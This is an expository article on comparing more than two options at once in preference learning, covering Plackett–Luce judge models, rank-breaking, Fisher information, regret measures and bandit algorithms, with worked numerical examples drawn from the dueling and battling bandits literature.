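# Comparing more than two options at once in preference learning: effects on regret and sample efficiency

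## What is a multi-way comparison, and how is its benefit measured?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers how good options are from people's choices among them rather than from scores. It suits cases where people compare more reliably than they grade. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, argued that search engines are such a case. Clicks reveal fairly reliably which of two pages of results a user prefers, but it is unclear how anyone would learn from the user's behaviour that a page is worth 5.6. The simplest comparison is between two options, while a multi-way comparison offers three or more, in the hope that the system will learn from fewer questions or with less loss while it learns.

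Suppose a judge reads five answers to the same question. The judge could name the best one, or name the best two in order, or rank all five. The five answers form the comparison set, whose size is k. Here k = 5, and the system may have drawn the five from a much larger pool of n options. Putting one such set to the judge takes one round. If the judge names only the best answer, the system gets winner feedback, and there are 5 possible replies. Naming the best two in order is top-m ranking feedback with m = 2, and allows 20 replies. A full ranking allows 120. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, treat all of these as one family, with winner feedback as the case m = 1 and a full ranking as the case m = k. (In fact m = k − 1 already gives the full ranking, since only one option then remains for last place.)

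### A model of the judge

A judge who sees the same five answers twice may not give the same reply twice, so the theory needs a model of how replies vary. Many of the theorems on multi-way comparisons assume the Plackett–Luce model. Luce supplied the underlying axiom of choice in 1959 and Plackett described the version for rankings in 1975, according to *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023). Each option i has a positive weight wᵢ, and its chance of winning is its share of the total weight in the comparison set:

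P(i wins) = wᵢ / (sum of the weights of all k options in the set)

A ranking is a series of such wins. The judge picks a winner, removes it, picks a winner from the remaining options, and repeats until every option is ranked. In top-m feedback, the judge stops after m picks.

Suppose three options A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1. The total is 6, so A wins with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6. If A wins, B and C remain with a total weight of 3, so B takes second place with probability 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other five rankings.

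| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A, C, B | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B, A, C | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 |
| B, C, A | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 |

This judge is quite noisy. The order that matches the weights is the most likely reply, but it comes up only a third of the time, and the best option is ranked last 15% of the time. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so weights of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same table.

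With two options, the formula reduces to wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) calls this model a standard choice in work on learning from pairs. In the example, A beats B with probability 3/5 and C with probability 3/4, and B beats C with probability 2/3.

The odds between A and B do not depend on what else is in the set. Among the three options, A wins 1/2 of the time and B wins 1/3, a ratio of 3 to 2. When only A and B are compared, they win 3/5 and 2/5 of the time, again 3 to 2. Adding a fourth option with weight 6 lowers their chances to 1/4 and 1/6, which is still 3 to 2. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is a strong assumption. If the new option were a near-copy of B, it would probably take most of its wins from B, but the model does not allow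 that. Some of the theorems change when the judge errs in a different way. The property is still convenient, because what a learner finds out about two options in one comparison set carries over to every other set.

The formula follows from a simple model of noise. In a random utility model, each option has a true value, the judge perceives that value plus a random error, and the judge chooses the option with the highest total. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain that this model produces Plackett–Luce when the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The true value is then the logarithm of the option's weight.

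Khetan and Oh also describe an equivalent race that makes the result easier to see. Each option has a clock that rings after a random, exponentially distributed time, with an average wait of 1 divided by the option's weight. The clocks of A, B and C then ring at rates of 3, 2 and 1 per unit of time. A's rate is half the total of 6, so A rings first half the time. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once A has rung, the remaining waits for B and C have the same distributions as at the start, and B comes second with probability 2/3. Taking minus the logarithm of each waiting time gives the options' true values plus Gumbel errors. Saha and Gopalan note that if the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the winning probabilities have no closed formula. This is probably one reason theorists favour the Gumbel version.

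### Breaking a reply into pairs

Many efficient algorithms accept only pairwise results. To use them on multi-way data, researchers convert each reply into the pairwise results it implies, which is called rank-breaking. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) gives an example with three options. When a wins among a, b and c, the learner records a over b and a over c, but nothing about b against c. With five options, a winner gives four pairs, a ranked top two gives seven, and a full ranking gives all ten.

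Under Plackett–Luce, rank-breaking produces pairs in the proportions given by Bradley–Terry. Suppose the judge with weights 3, 2 and 1 sees A, B and C in 600 rounds and names a winner each time. On average A wins 300 rounds, B 200 and C 100. Rank-breaking then yields 300 records of A over B and 200 of B over A, while the 100 rounds that C won add nothing to this pair. A wins 3/5 of the records for the pair, which matches its Bradley–Terry probability of beating B. Saha and Gopalan's learning algorithms use this fact to track estimates only for pairs, instead of for the enormous number of possible larger sets.

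However, the pairs from one ranking are not independent. A ranking of five answers yields ten pairs, all from a single judgment, so a judge who badly misreads the best answer can get up to four of them wrong at once. This does limited harm when the rankings are full. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that estimates from the split-up pairs still converge to the truth, though less efficiently than estimates that treat each ranking as a whole. Khetan and Oh warn that when judges reveal only scattered parts of an order, giving every implied pair equal weight can leave an error that no amount of data removes.

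### Sample complexity, regret and the suboptimality gap

Whether a larger comparison set helps depends on what the learner is trying to minimize. If the aim is only to find a good option, the natural measure is sample complexity, the number of rounds the learner needs. Saha and Gopalan define this aim precisely using a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. An option is good enough if it would beat the best option with probability above 1/2 − ε. The learner chooses comparison sets as it goes, then stops and names one option, which must be good enough with probability at least 1 − δ. In the running example, B beats A 40% of the time, so B is good enough at ε = 0.15 but not at ε = 0.05. C beats A only 25% of the time, so it is not good enough at either tolerance. With δ = 0.05, at most one run in twenty may end on an option that is not good enough.

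Sample complexity does not measure how good the options shown to the judge were. That is reasonable when the judge is a paid annotator but less so when the judge is a customer, because a search engine that tests a bad ranking on real users gives them bad results. Regret is the total loss from showing options worse than the best while learning. For each option shown, Yue and Joachims take the probability that the best option would beat it, minus one half, and sum these values over all T rounds. If A is the best option and beats B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.75, showing B and C adds 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 to the regret. The learner may also compare A with itself, which adds no regret, and it does so once it has found that A is best.

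Other accounting rules are in use, and with larger sets the choice among them matters a good deal. One can average the charges over the set instead of summing them. Or one can charge only for the best option on display, which Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, call weak regret. Here is what one round costs in the example under each rule:

| Options shown | Summed regret | Average regret | Weak regret |
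|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| A, B and C | 0.35 | about 0.117 | 0 |

Adding A to the pair leaves the round's regret unchanged, cuts it by a third, or reduces it to zero, depending on how the options' regrets are combined. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) uses the average, but measures each option's regret by its shortfall in weight, with the best weight set to 1, rather than in win probability. This difference matters less than how the regrets are combined, because it multiplies each option's regret by a factor between two and four.

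A learner can have low sample complexity but high regret. Yue and colleagues point out that the most efficient known methods for finding the best of n options by noisy comparisons use many of those comparisons on options far from the best. This does no harm when every comparison counts equally, but it adds a lot of regret when showing worse options carries a larger penalty.

In a third arrangement, common in training language models, the system learns from comparisons that have already been collected. It learns a policy, a rule that picks an answer for each prompt. Zhu and colleagues judge the policy by its suboptimality gap, the average difference in true reward between the best answer to a prompt and the answer the policy picks. Reward here is the logarithm of the Plackett–Luce weight. If a policy picks the best answer for half the prompts and an answer whose reward is 0.4 below the best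 for the other half, its gap is 0.2. The gap does not count the poor answers that labellers had to read while making the comparisons.

### What the theorems count, and what they leave out

Theorists usually state these quantities only up to a constant factor. O(f) means at most some constant times f once the problem is large, Ω(f) means at least some constant times f, and Θ(f) means both. A tilde, as in Õ(f), drops logarithmic factors as well. For example, Saha and Gopalan give the sample complexity of finding a good-enough option from pairs as O((n/ε²) ln(1/δ)). Doubling the number of options n doubles this figure, and halving the tolerance ε quadruples it. Cutting the failure probability δ twentyfold, from 0.05 to 0.0025, only doubles it, because ln(1/δ) rises from about 3 to about 6.

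The most important property of regret is how fast it grows with the number of rounds, T. Regret proportional to T means that the learner keeps losing at the same average rate. When regret is sublinear, the average loss per round falls towards zero, at a speed that depends heavily on the growth rate. For example, at T = 10,000, √T is 100 and ln T is about 9.

The constant hidden by O( ) notation matters especially for multi-way comparisons. If sets of ten needed half as many rounds as pairs, both would have the same O( ), and a theorist could correctly say that the rate does not improve with the set size k. Such a result rules out a gain that keeps growing with k, but it still allows a fixed saving, which might matter a lot to someone with a labelling budget.

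These theorems also don't account for the judge's effort. Ranking ten answers counts as one round, the same as choosing between two, although a full ranking of ten gives the order of 45 pairs and surely takes the judge longer.

### From dueling to battling bandits

The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. In the classic bandit problem, a gambler picks one machine per round, sees what it pays, and tries to lose as little as possible while finding the best one. Yue and Joachims replaced the payout with a comparison between two options and called this the dueling bandits problem. They were motivated by interleaving, in which a search engine mixes the results of two ranking methods on one page and treats the user's clicks as votes. Yue and colleagues worked out the version with a finite list of options.

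Search engineers then learned to mix results from more than two ranking methods on a page, but they compared fixed sets, so poor methods stayed on the page until the end of the comparison. Brost, Seldin and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation*, let the learner choose which options to show in each round, and how many. The learner sees a noisy result for every pair in the set, and its regret for the round is the average over the options shown. They assumed a Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. Such an option may not exist, since A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Under the Plackett–Luce model, it always exists if one option has the largest weight.

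Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, fixed the size of the set and summed the regret over its options, because in uses such as clinical treatment every option tried has its own consequences. They allowed several kinds of feedback, from results for all pairs to a single winner. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Battle of Bandits*, used only the winner and called the problem battling bandits. They were surprised to find that, under their model of the judge, comparing k options at once gave no faster learning than comparing pairs. In their Plackett–Luce paper of the same year, they studied how the speed of learning depends on k and on whether the judge reports a winner or a ranking.

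The names are no longer used consistently. *Choice Bandits* reserves "multi-dueling" for learners that see pairwise results, while Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, use it for learners that see only the winner. Anyone comparing results from two papers therefore has to check what the judge reported in each.

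## How much information does one multi-way answer carry?

The information in a judge's reply can be measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as a pairwise comparison, carries at most 1 bit. Picking the best of k options carries at most log₂ k bits, and ranking all k carries at most log₂(k!) bits, where k! is the number of possible rankings. For ten options, which have 3,628,800 possible rankings, these limits are 3.3 bits for picking the best and 21.8 bits for a full ranking.

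Both figures are too high for a Plackett–Luce judge, because a bit count measures the variety of possible replies, and a noisy judge produces much of that variety by chance. If ten answers are equally good, the judge picks the winner at random, but recording the choice still takes 3.3 bits.

Now suppose that one of the ten is slightly better, with a weight of 1.1 against 1 for the others, and that the learner does not know which one it is. The better option wins 10.9% of the time instead of 10%. One reply then carries about 0.0006 bits about which option is better, while a comparison of two options drawn at random from the ten carries about 0.0003. The ten-way question is more informative, but only by a factor of about 1.9. (A learner can use the full log₂ k bits if the judge errs in a different way.)

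### Fisher information

Statisticians usually measure the value of noisy data by its Fisher information. This is higher when a slight change in an option's quality shifts the probabilities of the replies more, relative to how much the replies vary by chance. *Rank Centrality* (2012), a paper on ranking from pairwise comparisons, describes it as the amount of information that measurements carry about the quantity of interest.

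Fisher information is convenient here because it adds up over independent rounds, so one question with twice the information is as informative as two rounds. It also limits accuracy. By the Cramér–Rao bound, an estimate that is right on average has a variance of at least 1 divided by the total information. The simulations in *Rank Centrality* came very close to this bound, so it is a realistic guide to what a good learner can achieve.

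The calculation for Plackett–Luce is short. Take an option that wins with probability p, and raise its log-weight, the logarithm of its weight, by a small amount h. Its chance of winning rises by p(1 − p)h. Whether it wins is a yes-or-no outcome, with variance p(1 − p). The information about its log-weight is the squared rate of change divided by the variance:

[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

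In a comparison of two equally good options, p is 1/2, so the reply carries 1/4 unit of information about each option and 1/2 in total. If an option is compared 100 times with an equally good one whose weight is known, the replies carry 25 units of information about the first option. The standard error of its log-weight is then at least 1/√25 = 0.2, or about 5 percentage points in its chance of winning.

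With k equally good options, each wins with probability 1/k. Observing the winner gives (1/k)(1 − 1/k) of information about each option, or (k − 1)/k in total across all k.

The information in a ranking is the sum of the information in its successive picks. A pick from s equally good options contributes 1 − 1/s. In a top-m ranking of k options, s runs from k down to k − m + 1. In a full ranking, s runs down to 2, and the total is k − H_k, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. With five options, the four picks contribute 4/5 + 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or about 2.72.

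Dividing these totals by 1/2, the information in one comparison of two equally good options, gives the number of pair-equivalents:

| What the judge reports | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Top two, in order | 1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Full ranking | 1 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| *Number of pairs in the full ranking* | 1 | 10 | 45 |

Since the options are equally good, the information is spread evenly over the pairs in the set. Choosing the best of five options gives as much information as 1.6 independent pairwise comparisons divided evenly among the ten possible pairs.

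The table is a new calculation, but published results support it. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, derive the formula for full rankings in a slightly different form, and Khetan and Oh give the corresponding formula for top-m rankings. The formulas also fit simulations by Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*. The simulations used 1,000 options of similar quality in sets of five, with the best option beating the worst about 73% of the time. The average standard error was 0.234 when only winners were recorded, 0.166 with the top two and 0.124 with full rankings. Variance is the square of the standard error, so a full ranking carried about 3.6 times as much information as a winner alone, compared with 3.4 times under the formula.

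### Why a winner is worth less than two comparisons

The value (k − 1)/k stays below 1 however large the set is, so naming a winner from equally good options always gives less information than two pairwise comparisons. With a larger set, the learner gets information about more options at once but less about each one. The information per option falls from 0.25 in a pair to 0.16 in a set of five and 0.09 in a set of ten.

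Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, describe the same effect: a good option is less likely to win a single draw against many rivals than against one. They use this to explain why, as they prove, larger sets do not improve the rate of learning with winner feedback.

They also offer a rule of thumb that a winner provides on the order of ln k bits, which they consider not much more than a pair provides. This is roughly right, but taken literally it allows the gain to keep growing with the set. Going from ten options to a thousand triples the bits in a winner, from 3.3 to 10, but raises its value in pair-equivalents only from 1.8 to just under 2. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) likewise found that for winners from sets of bounded size, k affects the error only by a constant factor.

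Counting bits is also misleading when comparing numerical scores with choices between two options. A score can carry many bits and a choice at most one, but Shah and colleagues show that the error shrinks at the same rate with both, up to a constant factor. That factor can be modest. If a judge perceives the difference between two equally good options with normally distributed noise, reporting only which one seems better keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the Fisher information in the perceived difference.

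The rule of thumb works better for rankings. Saha and Gopalan note that a top-m ranking provides on the order of m ln k bits, about m times as many as a winner. Fisher information gives nearly the same factor when m is small compared with k. For example, ranking the top three of ten equally good options gives 2.96 times as much information as naming only the winner. In longer rankings, the factor falls further below m because the last picks come from small sets. Ranking all ten takes nine picks, which together give 7.9 times as much information as the first pick alone.

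Saha and Gopalan give a more rigorous argument for the factor of m in *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the replies distinguish one possible set of weights from another. The divergence for a ranking is the sum of the divergences for its successive picks, and they show that this sum is at most m times their upper bound for a reply that names only the winner. For weights that differ only slightly, the divergence is proportional to Fisher information, so their argument and the calculation above both add up the information from successive picks.

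### Why the pairs in a ranking overlap

The number of pairs in a ranking grows much faster than the number of picks. A top-m ranking of k options implies m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairwise results, according to *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019). A full ranking of ten options therefore implies 45 pairwise results, but it carries only as much information as 14.1 comparisons.

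The gap arises because pairs taken from one ranking are dependent. Suppose a judge ranks three equally good options, A, B and C. A beats B half the time and C half the time. If these results were independent, A would beat both a quarter of the time, but it comes first a third of the time. The correlation between the two results is 1/3.

Under Plackett–Luce, two pairs from one ranking are independent if they have no option in common. Hajek and colleagues therefore study a form of rank-breaking that keeps only non-overlapping pairs, and *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) uses the same method. However, a ranking of ten options yields only five such pairs, so the learner discards nearly two-thirds of the information.

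It is better to keep all the pairs and allow for their overlap. Han and Xu give a formula for the variance of estimates that weight every pair equally. For equally good options, their formula implies that each pair from a full ranking of k options is worth 3/(k + 1) of an independent comparison. The ten pairs from a ranking of five are worth 5 comparisons, and the 45 pairs from a ranking of ten are worth 12.3. That second figure is 87% of the information in the whole ranking, so the estimates are quite good. But a learner that treated the 45 pairs as independent would calculate margins of error about half as wide as they should be.

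In Han and Xu's simulations with sets of five, splitting the rankings into all their pairs gave a standard error of 0.130, compared with 0.124 for whole rankings. Computing the standard errors took about 7 seconds for the pairs and 143 seconds for the whole rankings, which helps explain why analysts still split rankings.

Overlap is a bigger problem when judges compare sets of different sizes. In one of Khetan and Oh's simulations, 1,024 judges each ranked their top 8 of 128 options, and another 81,920 judges each chose between two. Each ranking implies 988 pairs, so the rankings supplied about a million pairs, roughly twelve times the number of direct comparisons. But by the formula for equally good options, each ranking carries only about as much information as 16 direct comparisons, so all the rankings together carry about a fifth as much information as the direct comparisons.

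Khetan and Oh divide the weight of each pair by the number of rivals that the chosen option beat in that pick, so each pick counts about equally whether it came from two options or 128. Without this correction, the mean squared error in the simulation was roughly ten times as large.

### When the options are unequal

Equally good options are the hard case for a learner. A learner that chooses its own comparison sets can discard clearly worse options early, so it is likely to use many of its rounds to compare nearly equal ones. But the figures change when the options differ a lot.

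The total information in a winner is 1 minus the sum of the squared winning probabilities. Suppose one option has a weight of 9 and nine others each have a weight of 1. The strong option beats any one of the others 90% of the time, so a comparison between them carries only 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an evenly matched pair. Against all nine at once, the strong option wins only half the time, and the answer carries 0.72, four times as much as the lopsided comparison. A winner can therefore carry more information than two pairwise comparisons when those comparisons are lopsided. Some of this information may be of little use, however, because the total counts information about weak options as fully as information about strong ones.

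Longer rankings also carry more information per option shown. Hajek and colleagues simulated rankings of 1,024 options and split them into progressively smaller sets, keeping the total number of options shown the same. When the options were equally good, going from very long rankings to pairs raised the mean squared error about fourfold. This matches the formula, in which the information per option in a full ranking of k options is (k − H_k)/k, rising from 1/4 for a pair towards 1 for a very long ranking.

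The limit of 1 is the information the learner would get by seeing the judge's noisy impression of the option directly, so a very long ranking loses almost no information by reporting only the order. When Hajek and colleagues made the options differ enough that the best beat the worst 98% of the time, switching from long rankings to pairs raised the error about sixfold.

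## Does a larger set help find the best option when only the winner is reported?

In the worst case, a larger set saves at most a constant factor. Saha and Gopalan prove that, under the Plackett–Luce model, a learner that sees only winners needs on the order of (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) rounds to find a near-best option, whatever the set size k. With n = 100 options, a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and an error probability of δ = 0.05, that is about 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The figure is the same for pairs and for sets of fifty, even though sets of fifty can show every option in two rounds and pairs need fifty.

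### Why a set of fifty reveals little more than a pair

To prove that no learner can do better, Saha and Gopalan construct a pool in which the best option is hard to confirm. With ε = 0.1, option 1 has a weight of 1.5 and the other 99 options each have a weight of 1. Option 1 beats each of the others 60% of the time, so they fall just outside the tolerance and the learner must name option 1.

They then alter the pool by raising the weight of one other option, a, from 1 to 2.25. Option a now beats option 1 in 60% of their comparisons, so a is the only acceptable answer. Any of the 99 other options could be the one raised, which gives 99 altered pools.

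A reliable learner names option 1 at least 95% of the time in the original pool and at most 5% of the time in each altered pool. It can do this only if the replies it collects differ enough between the pools. Saha and Gopalan measure this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A lemma from earlier work on bandits implies that the divergence must total at least ln(1/(2.4δ)) over all the rounds, or about 2.1 in this example. The learner must reach that total separately for each of the 99 altered pools.

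A round that leaves out option a adds nothing to the total for a, because the other weights have not changed. A round that includes a adds something, but less in a larger set. In a pair of ordinary options, raising a lifts its chance of winning from 50% to 69%. In a set of fifty ordinary options, the same change lifts it from 2% to 4.4%, which takes many more rounds to notice. If R is the ratio of the best weight to the ordinary weight (here 1.5), one round adds at most

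(1/k)(R − 1/R)²

to the total for each option in the set. But the set tests up to k options at once, so k cancels. Summed over all the options, a round adds at most (R − 1/R)², or about 0.69, whatever the size of the set. The learner needs 2.1 for each of 99 options, so it needs at least 99 × 2.1/0.69, or about 300 rounds. For smaller tolerances, (R − 1/R)² shrinks in proportion to ε² (it is never more than 256ε²), which is why the theorem has ε² in the denominator.

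For simplicity, the proof rounds a factor of (k − 1)/k up to 1. With that factor restored, the minimum is about 604 rounds for pairs, 336 for sets of ten and 308 for sets of fifty. These minimums allow large sets to halve the number of rounds, in line with the limit of two pair-equivalents for a winner among equally good options, but they don't allow a saving that keeps growing with k.

Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018), in *PAC Ranking from Pairwise and Listwise Queries*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They represent each option as a slot machine that pays out with a probability equal to the option's weight. To imitate a judge who compares k options, a learner picks one of the k machines at random for each play and stops when one pays out. Each machine's chance of being the one that pays out is exactly its Plackett–Luce probability of winning. If every machine pays out at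 least half the time, the imitation takes at most two plays on average, however many machines there are. So if large sets let a learner find the best options in far fewer rounds, the same method would find the best slot machines in far fewer plays, which earlier theorists had proved impossible.

This argument requires that no weight be more than a fixed multiple of any other. Ren and colleagues' theorem also covers slightly different goals from Saha and Gopalan's, namely finding the top six or more options, or ranking every option.

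### Testing options against a reference

The simplest of Saha and Gopalan's algorithms, Trace-the-Best, keeps one option as a reference and makes a single pass through the pool:

1. Put the reference in a set with k − 1 new options, and show this set for (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) rounds.
2. Find the option with the most wins. If it is not the reference, compare the two by rank-breaking, which means counting only the rounds that one of them won.
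3. If the challenger won more than 1/2 + ε/2 of those rounds (55% in the example), make it the new reference. Otherwise, keep the old one.
4. Discard the rest of the set, bring in the next k − 1 options, and repeat until none are left. Return the reference.

With 100 options and sets of ten, the 99 options other than the first reference form 11 groups of nine. Each group takes about 16,600 rounds, for a total of about 182,000. With pairs, there are 99 groups, each taking about 3,300 rounds, for a total of about 328,000.

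Larger sets mean fewer groups, but each group needs more rounds because the wins are divided among more options. In a set of ten, some option must win at least a tenth of the rounds, so the comparison between the top winner and the reference uses at least 1,659 rounds. To guarantee the same number with sets of fifty, the learner would need to show each set for five times as many rounds.

The upper bound on the number of rounds Trace-the-Best needs is about 540 times the lower bound, so the theory is a poor guide to how many rounds a learner would need in practice. It is a better guide to the effect of set size, because both bounds fall by a factor of 1.8 when sets grow from two options to ten.

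Trace-the-Best has ln(n/δ) where the lower bound has ln(1/δ), so it matches the lower bound only when δ is below 1/n. Another of their algorithms, Halving-Battle, closes this gap. It shows each group for a fixed number of rounds, keeps the options whose win counts are at or above the group's median, and regroups the survivors, without using a reference. A good option only has to stay out of the bottom half, which is easier to guarantee than a correct result against every rival. The algorithm tightens its tolerance by a quarter at each stage, so each surviving option needs about 16/9 times as many rounds. But half the options have gone, so each stage takes roughly 8/9 as many rounds as the one before, and the total stays within a constant multiple of the number in the first stage.

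Halving-Battle must be able to show sets of fewer than k options, since fewer than k remain at the end. If every set must contain exactly k options, Saha and Gopalan's best guarantee is of order (n/ε²) ln(k/δ). They conjecture that the extra ln k is unavoidable unless δ is small. If so, large sets would be slightly harmful, since with δ = 0.05 the logarithm rises from 3.7 for pairs to 6.9 for sets of fifty. The conjecture is plausible because when k = n, the learner has to show the same set every time and can never concentrate on the options still in contention.

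### Why the broken pairs are reliable

Trace-the-Best may compare two options without ever showing them as a pair. Rank-breaking gives the right proportions on average, but a guarantee also requires a limit on how far the observed proportions can differ from those averages by chance.

Saha and Gopalan prove such a limit. Suppose options A and B are both in every set and have won at least v rounds between them. The probability that A's share of those wins is too high by η or more is at most e^(−2vη²), and the same limit applies if it is too low. This is Hoeffding's inequality, the standard limit for v independent coin tosses. So the rounds that A or B won are as reliable as the same number of direct comparisons between them. In the example, v is 1,659 and η is 0.05, so the probability of an error this large in a given direction is at most 1 in 4,000.

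The proof replaces the judge with an equivalent procedure. Before the first round, the procedure generates a long list of results between A and B, each drawn with the true pairwise probability. In each round, a separate coin toss determines whether the winner comes from this pair or from the rest of the set. If it comes from the pair, the next result on the list determines whether A or B wins.

This procedure produces winners with the same probabilities as a Plackett–Luce judge because of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Whatever else is in the set, A has the same expected share of the rounds won by either option in the pair. The other options affect how quickly the learner works through the list, but not the results on it.

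The lemma allows the sets to change from round to round, but not in response to which options have been winning. A learner that checked the score after every round, and stopped showing the pair as soon as A was ahead, would overestimate A. Trace-the-Best avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds for each group in advance, adapting only between groups, and starting a new count for each new group.

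### Ranking all the options

Larger sets do not help much with ranking the whole pool either. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, Saha and Gopalan set the largest weight to 1 and allow a ranking to put two options in the wrong order only if their weights differ by less than ε. They show that finding such a ranking takes on the order of (n/ε²) ln(n/δ) rounds for every set size k. With the same n, ε and δ as before, that is about 76,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, compared with 30,000 for finding one good option.

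The lower bound applies to learners whose behaviour does not depend on how the options are labelled. The extra ln n comes from the number of possible errors. In the pool that Saha and Gopalan construct, any of about n/2 options could end up on the wrong side of the middle, so such a learner must keep the probability of each error below about δ divided by n/2.

Their algorithm Beat-the-Pivot also relies on a reference. It first finds a near-best option, the pivot, and includes it in every set. It then estimates how often each other option beats the pivot and ranks the options by these estimates. With 100 options, it estimates 99 probabilities instead of one for each of the 4,950 possible pairs. It can put two options in the right order even if they never appear in the same set.

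### When most of the options are weak

The pools in these proofs are hard by design, because every option is close to the best. Many real pools also contain options that hardly ever win. Chen, Li and Mao (2017), in *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking*, calculated how the number of rounds depends on the actual weights. One of their examples is an online retailer that looks for the best handbag designs by showing each customer several and recording which one the customer chooses.

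Chen and colleagues require the exact top options, with no tolerance. If the goal is the single best option, and its weight is 1, their result simplifies to a sum of three terms:

n/k + (sum of the other weights) + (sum of 1/(1 − wᵢ)² over rivals with wᵢ of at least 1/2)

Up to constant and logarithmic factors, this many rounds are both necessary and sufficient. They are necessary even if the learner knows all the weights in advance and only has to work out which option has which. The set size appears only in n/k, the number of rounds it takes to show every option once. Here is the sum for three pools of 100 options:

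| Weights in the pool | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1, ninety-nine 0.01 | 51 | 11 | 3 |
| One 1, one 0.9, ninety-eight 0.01 | 152 | 112 | 104 |
| One 1, ninety-nine 0.99 | about 990,000 | about 990,000 | about 990,000 |

When every rival is weak, finding the best option with sets of fifty takes about one-seventeenth as many rounds as with pairs. A single strong rival reduces the saving to about a third, because most of the rounds go to telling the top two apart. When all the rivals are strong, set size makes no visible difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that pairs are as helpful as larger sets unless the pool is very easy.

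These figures are useful for comparing pools but not for predicting how many comparisons an algorithm will need, because the logarithmic factors can be very large. Ren and colleagues report that the guarantee for Chen and colleagues' algorithm, with its default settings, includes a factor of (ln n)¹⁴, which is about 2 billion for 100 options.

*From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, also by Saha and Gopalan, gives a guarantee with much smaller logarithms. To find the single best option, their algorithm PAC-Wrapper needs a number of rounds of order

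(Θ/k) × (sum over the other options of 1/Δᵢ²)

times ln(k/δ) and a second logarithm that depends on the gaps. Here Θ is the sum of the k largest weights and Δᵢ is the gap between the weight of option i and the best weight, which is again 1. For sets of ten with weights 1, 0.01, 0.01 and so on, Θ is 1.09 and the factor Θ/k is 0.109. With weights 1, 0.99, 0.99 and so on, Θ is 9.91 and the factor is 0.991, so the bound is almost the same as if the factor were absent.

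PAC-Wrapper works in phases with a shrinking tolerance:

1. Find an option that is probably within the current tolerance of the best, and use it as the reference.
2. Divide the remaining options into groups of k − 1 and add the reference to each group.
3. Show each group for long enough to compare its members with the reference, using rank-breaking to count wins.
4. Discard every option whose share of wins against the reference is below 1/2 minus the tolerance. Halve the tolerance and start again.

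The tolerance starts at 1/8, so options that clearly win less than 37.5% of the time against the reference drop out in the first phase. Closer options remain until the tolerance is small enough to exclude them.

PAC-Wrapper saves rounds because it adjusts step 3 to the strength of the group. Trace-the-Best shows every group for a number of rounds proportional to k. PAC-Wrapper first estimates the total weight of the group relative to the reference, and shows the group for a number of rounds proportional to that total. A reference among weak options wins most of the rounds, so it quickly builds up a record against all of them. Suppose the best option is the reference and the learner wants it to win 100 times:

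| Weights of the other options | Rounds per rival, pairs | Rounds per rival, sets of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 110 |

With weak rivals, a set of ten takes 109 rounds to produce 100 wins for the reference, and each win counts against all nine rivals. With strong rivals, it takes 991 rounds. Larger sets therefore reduce the number of rounds needed per rival about eightfold when the rivals are weak, but only 1.8-fold, the same constant factor as before, when they are strong.

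The slot machines also explain the factor. Imitating a comparison of the k strongest options takes k/Θ plays on average. That is about one play for the strong set of ten but about nine for the weak set, because most of its machines almost never pay out. One reply about the weak set can therefore give as much information as up to nine plays.

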